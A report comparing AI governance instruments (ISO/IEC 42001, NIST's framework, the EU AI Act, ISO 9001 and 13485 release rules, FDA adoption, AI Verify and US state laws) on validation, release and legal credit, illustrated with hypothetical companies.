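Suppose two energy suppliers test their chatbots. One chatbot replies correctly to 19 of 20 customer messages, and the other to 1,900 of 2,000. Both score 95%, but at a 95% confidence level, the first chatbot's true rate of correct replies could be as low as 78%, while the second's is at least 94%. Both suppliers can enter "validation test completed" next to Measure 2.5 and B.6.2.4 in the crosswalk, which has no column for this difference.

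The two documents also differ in wording. Measure 2.5 describes a result, which is that the organisation has demonstrated that the system is valid and reliable. Control A.6.2.4 makes a weaker demand, requiring the organisation only to define and document its verification and validation measures. But an organisation that has included A.6.2.4 and ignores it could lose its certificate, while ignoring Measure 2.5 has no consequences.

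Dhiman argues that crosswalks tend to hide three differences that better matching cannot remove. The instruments differ in legal status and in what they govern. The EU AI Act covers AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, and NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk. They also differ in how they determine what is risky. The Act mostly relies on lists of uses, so a recruitment tool is high-risk before anyone has measured its errors, while NIST expects the organisation to assess the risk in context.

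A crosswalk is still useful for finding records that can be used twice. The X-ray company can use the same test report for Measure 2.5 and for its ISO/IEC 42001 audit, although the report might be good enough for one and not the other.

### Release under ISO 9001 and ISO 13485

ISO 9001 applies to quality management in any industry, and ISO 13485 to quality management for medical devices. Both use "shall" in their release rules. The table compares these rules with the deployment control in the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

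| Clause | Wording | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001:2015, 8.6 | Release "shall not proceed until the planned arrangements have been satisfactorily completed" | "unless otherwise approved by a relevant authority and, as applicable, by the customer" |
| ISO 13485:2016, 7.3.7 | Validation "shall be completed prior to release for use of the product to the customer" | None in the clause |
| ISO 13485:2016, 8.2.6 | Release "shall not proceed until the planned and documented arrangements have been satisfactorily completed" | None in the clause |
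| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, A.6.2.5 | The organisation shall "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment" | None, but the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate |

The "planned arrangements" in ISO 9001 are the checks the organisation has decided to make. A "relevant authority" is usually someone in the organisation with the power to approve a release.

Suppose the X-ray company has planned a trial in three hospitals before release. The trial is running late, and a customer wants the software on Monday.

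- Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company can change its plan and treat the trial as something to finish after deployment, because the guidance on release criteria is not binding.
- Under ISO 9001, it has to wait unless an authorised manager, and the customer where applicable, approves an early release. Its records must show who authorised the release.
- Under ISO 13485, the company has to wait if the trial is part of its validation, and a manager's signature does not change that. It could drop the trial from the validation plan only if its other evidence showed that the software was suitable for its intended use and medical-device law allowed it.

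Read literally, A.6.2.5 is stricter than ISO 9001 in one respect, because it doesn't let a manager approve an exception. In practice, the word "appropriate" gives an organisation at least as much leeway. The ISO 9001 exception also helps later investigators because the approver's name is recorded, whereas an organisation that quietly changes its own requirement may leave less evidence.

ISO 13485 has further rules that would settle several questions ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open:

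- The validation plan shall include methods, acceptance criteria and, as appropriate, statistical techniques with a rationale for the sample size. The stroke company's calculation that it needed 149 cases is the kind of reasoning this calls for.
- The manufacturer shall validate a representative product. It could not rely on tests of a large model and then ship a smaller one without showing that the two were equivalent.
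- Before first use, the manufacturer shall validate software that it uses in its quality management system. This would probably include the script that calculates the X-ray software's detection rate.

Neither standard sets an error rate. A manufacturer with lenient acceptance criteria could complete its validation and release a poor product, unless a regulator or customer objected.

The looser rule in ISO/IEC 42001 is partly justified because the standard also covers organisations that only use AI and have nothing to release. The release rules in the two older standards concern products and services for customers, so they would not normally cover the ranking tool that the retail chain built for its own recruiters, but A.6.2.5 would. A company that sells AI can be certified to both ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The firmer release rule in ISO 9001 then also applies to its AI products if they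 are within the scope of its quality management system.

The ISO 9001 wording above comes from the 2015 edition. Companies revising their procedures should work from the September 2026 edition. The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 is still current.

### The US regulator's adoption of ISO 13485

A voluntary standard can become binding when a regulator adopts it. On 2 February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its quality rules for medical devices with ISO 13485:2016. Its Quality Management System Regulation incorporates the standard by reference, so the requirement to validate before release is now part of US law for the devices it covers. The design and validation clauses apply even to low-risk devices if those devices are automated with software.

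The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection. Its inspectors can also read internal audit reports and management reviews, which the old rules generally let manufacturers withhold. If the X-ray company sold its software in the United States, an inspector could find out that the company's own auditors had reported missing test results. The regulation names the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, so a later edition would not change the law until the FDA amended the regulation.

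A legislature or regulator could do the same with ISO/IEC 42001. It would probably have to make control A.6.2.4 compulsory first, or companies could comply by giving a well-argued reason for not testing.

### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines questions about an organisation's processes with technical tests of the AI system. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed and launched it in 2022. The agency also set up the AI Verify Foundation, which now maintains the software and makes it freely available.

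For the process checks, a company answers questions and supplies documents as evidence. For the technical tests, it connects its model and test data to the software, which measures fairness, robustness and explainability. The X-ray company could use it to compare miss rates for men and women, measure how far accuracy falls when the images are blurred, and find which parts of an image influence the result most. The software then produces a report that combines the test results with the company's answers.

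This part of the toolkit suits models that sort items into classes or predict numbers. The foundation has a separate toolkit, Moonshot, for benchmarking and red-teaming language models.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* only loosely matches the foundation's checks to ISO/IEC 42001. It puts control A.6.2.4 in a group of seven controls and matches the whole group to about 30 checks on subjects such as reproducibility, security and human oversight. A company therefore cannot tell which checks would satisfy A.6.2.4, or whether any single one would.

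Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify supplies tests, which makes results easier to compare between companies. But it does not set a pass mark, and its report does not guarantee that a system is safe. The company also chooses the test data, so AI Verify would not correct a score inflated by leakage from the training data. An outside tester who brought new images could avoid this problem.

### US state laws that give legal credit

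Several US states have used these documents in their laws, in different ways.

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 gave companies the most explicit legal credit for following these standards. A company could defend itself against the state's attorney general if it had found and corrected a violation itself and was following NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework. According to Dhiman, Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. Many older guides to ISO/IEC 42001 still advertise this defence, but companies should no longer rely on it.

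Texas has a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The defence can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to NIST's framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a certified company could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies. The defence may not matter often, because many of the law's prohibitions cover only intentional misconduct, such as developing AI to discriminate.

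Montana's Senate Bill 212, one of the laws that Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed, imposes a duty instead of offering a defence. An organisation that uses AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document, which is a much weaker requirement than conforming to one of them.

Where a law gives companies credit for following either the ISO/IEC standard or NIST's framework, the standard has a practical advantage. A company using the standard can show the court a certificate from an outside auditor, while a company that follows NIST's framework has only its own records and any review it has paid for. The certificate would not decide the case, particularly if it did not cover the system that caused the harm.

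Government purchasing, as well as legal credit, puts pressure on suppliers to follow NIST's framework. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, so a supplier that wants government contracts may in practice need to follow it, even though it is voluntary.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | What is judged | Who sets the thresholds | Can it block a release? | Who checks, and how often |
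|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation | Only if the system misses requirements that the organisation considers appropriate | Certification body, every year |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Each AI system and the provider's quality management | The provider, but an authority can overrule it | Yes | Provider or notified body before release; authorities afterwards, at no fixed interval |
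| EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) | The provider's quality management for AI under the Act | The provider, within the law | Yes, until validation is finished | As under the Act |
| NIST's framework | The organisation's management of AI risk | The organisation | No, but it recommends a decision on whether to proceed | The organisation, as often as it chooses |
| ISO 9001 | Quality management in general | The organisation and its customers | Yes, unless an authorised person approves | Certification body, every year |
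| ISO 13485 | Quality management for medical devices | The manufacturer, within device law | Yes, until validation is finished | Certification body, every year; in the US, FDA inspectors, depending on risk |
| AI Verify | The company's processes and the AI system's test results | The company | No | The company or a tester it hires, as often as it chooses |
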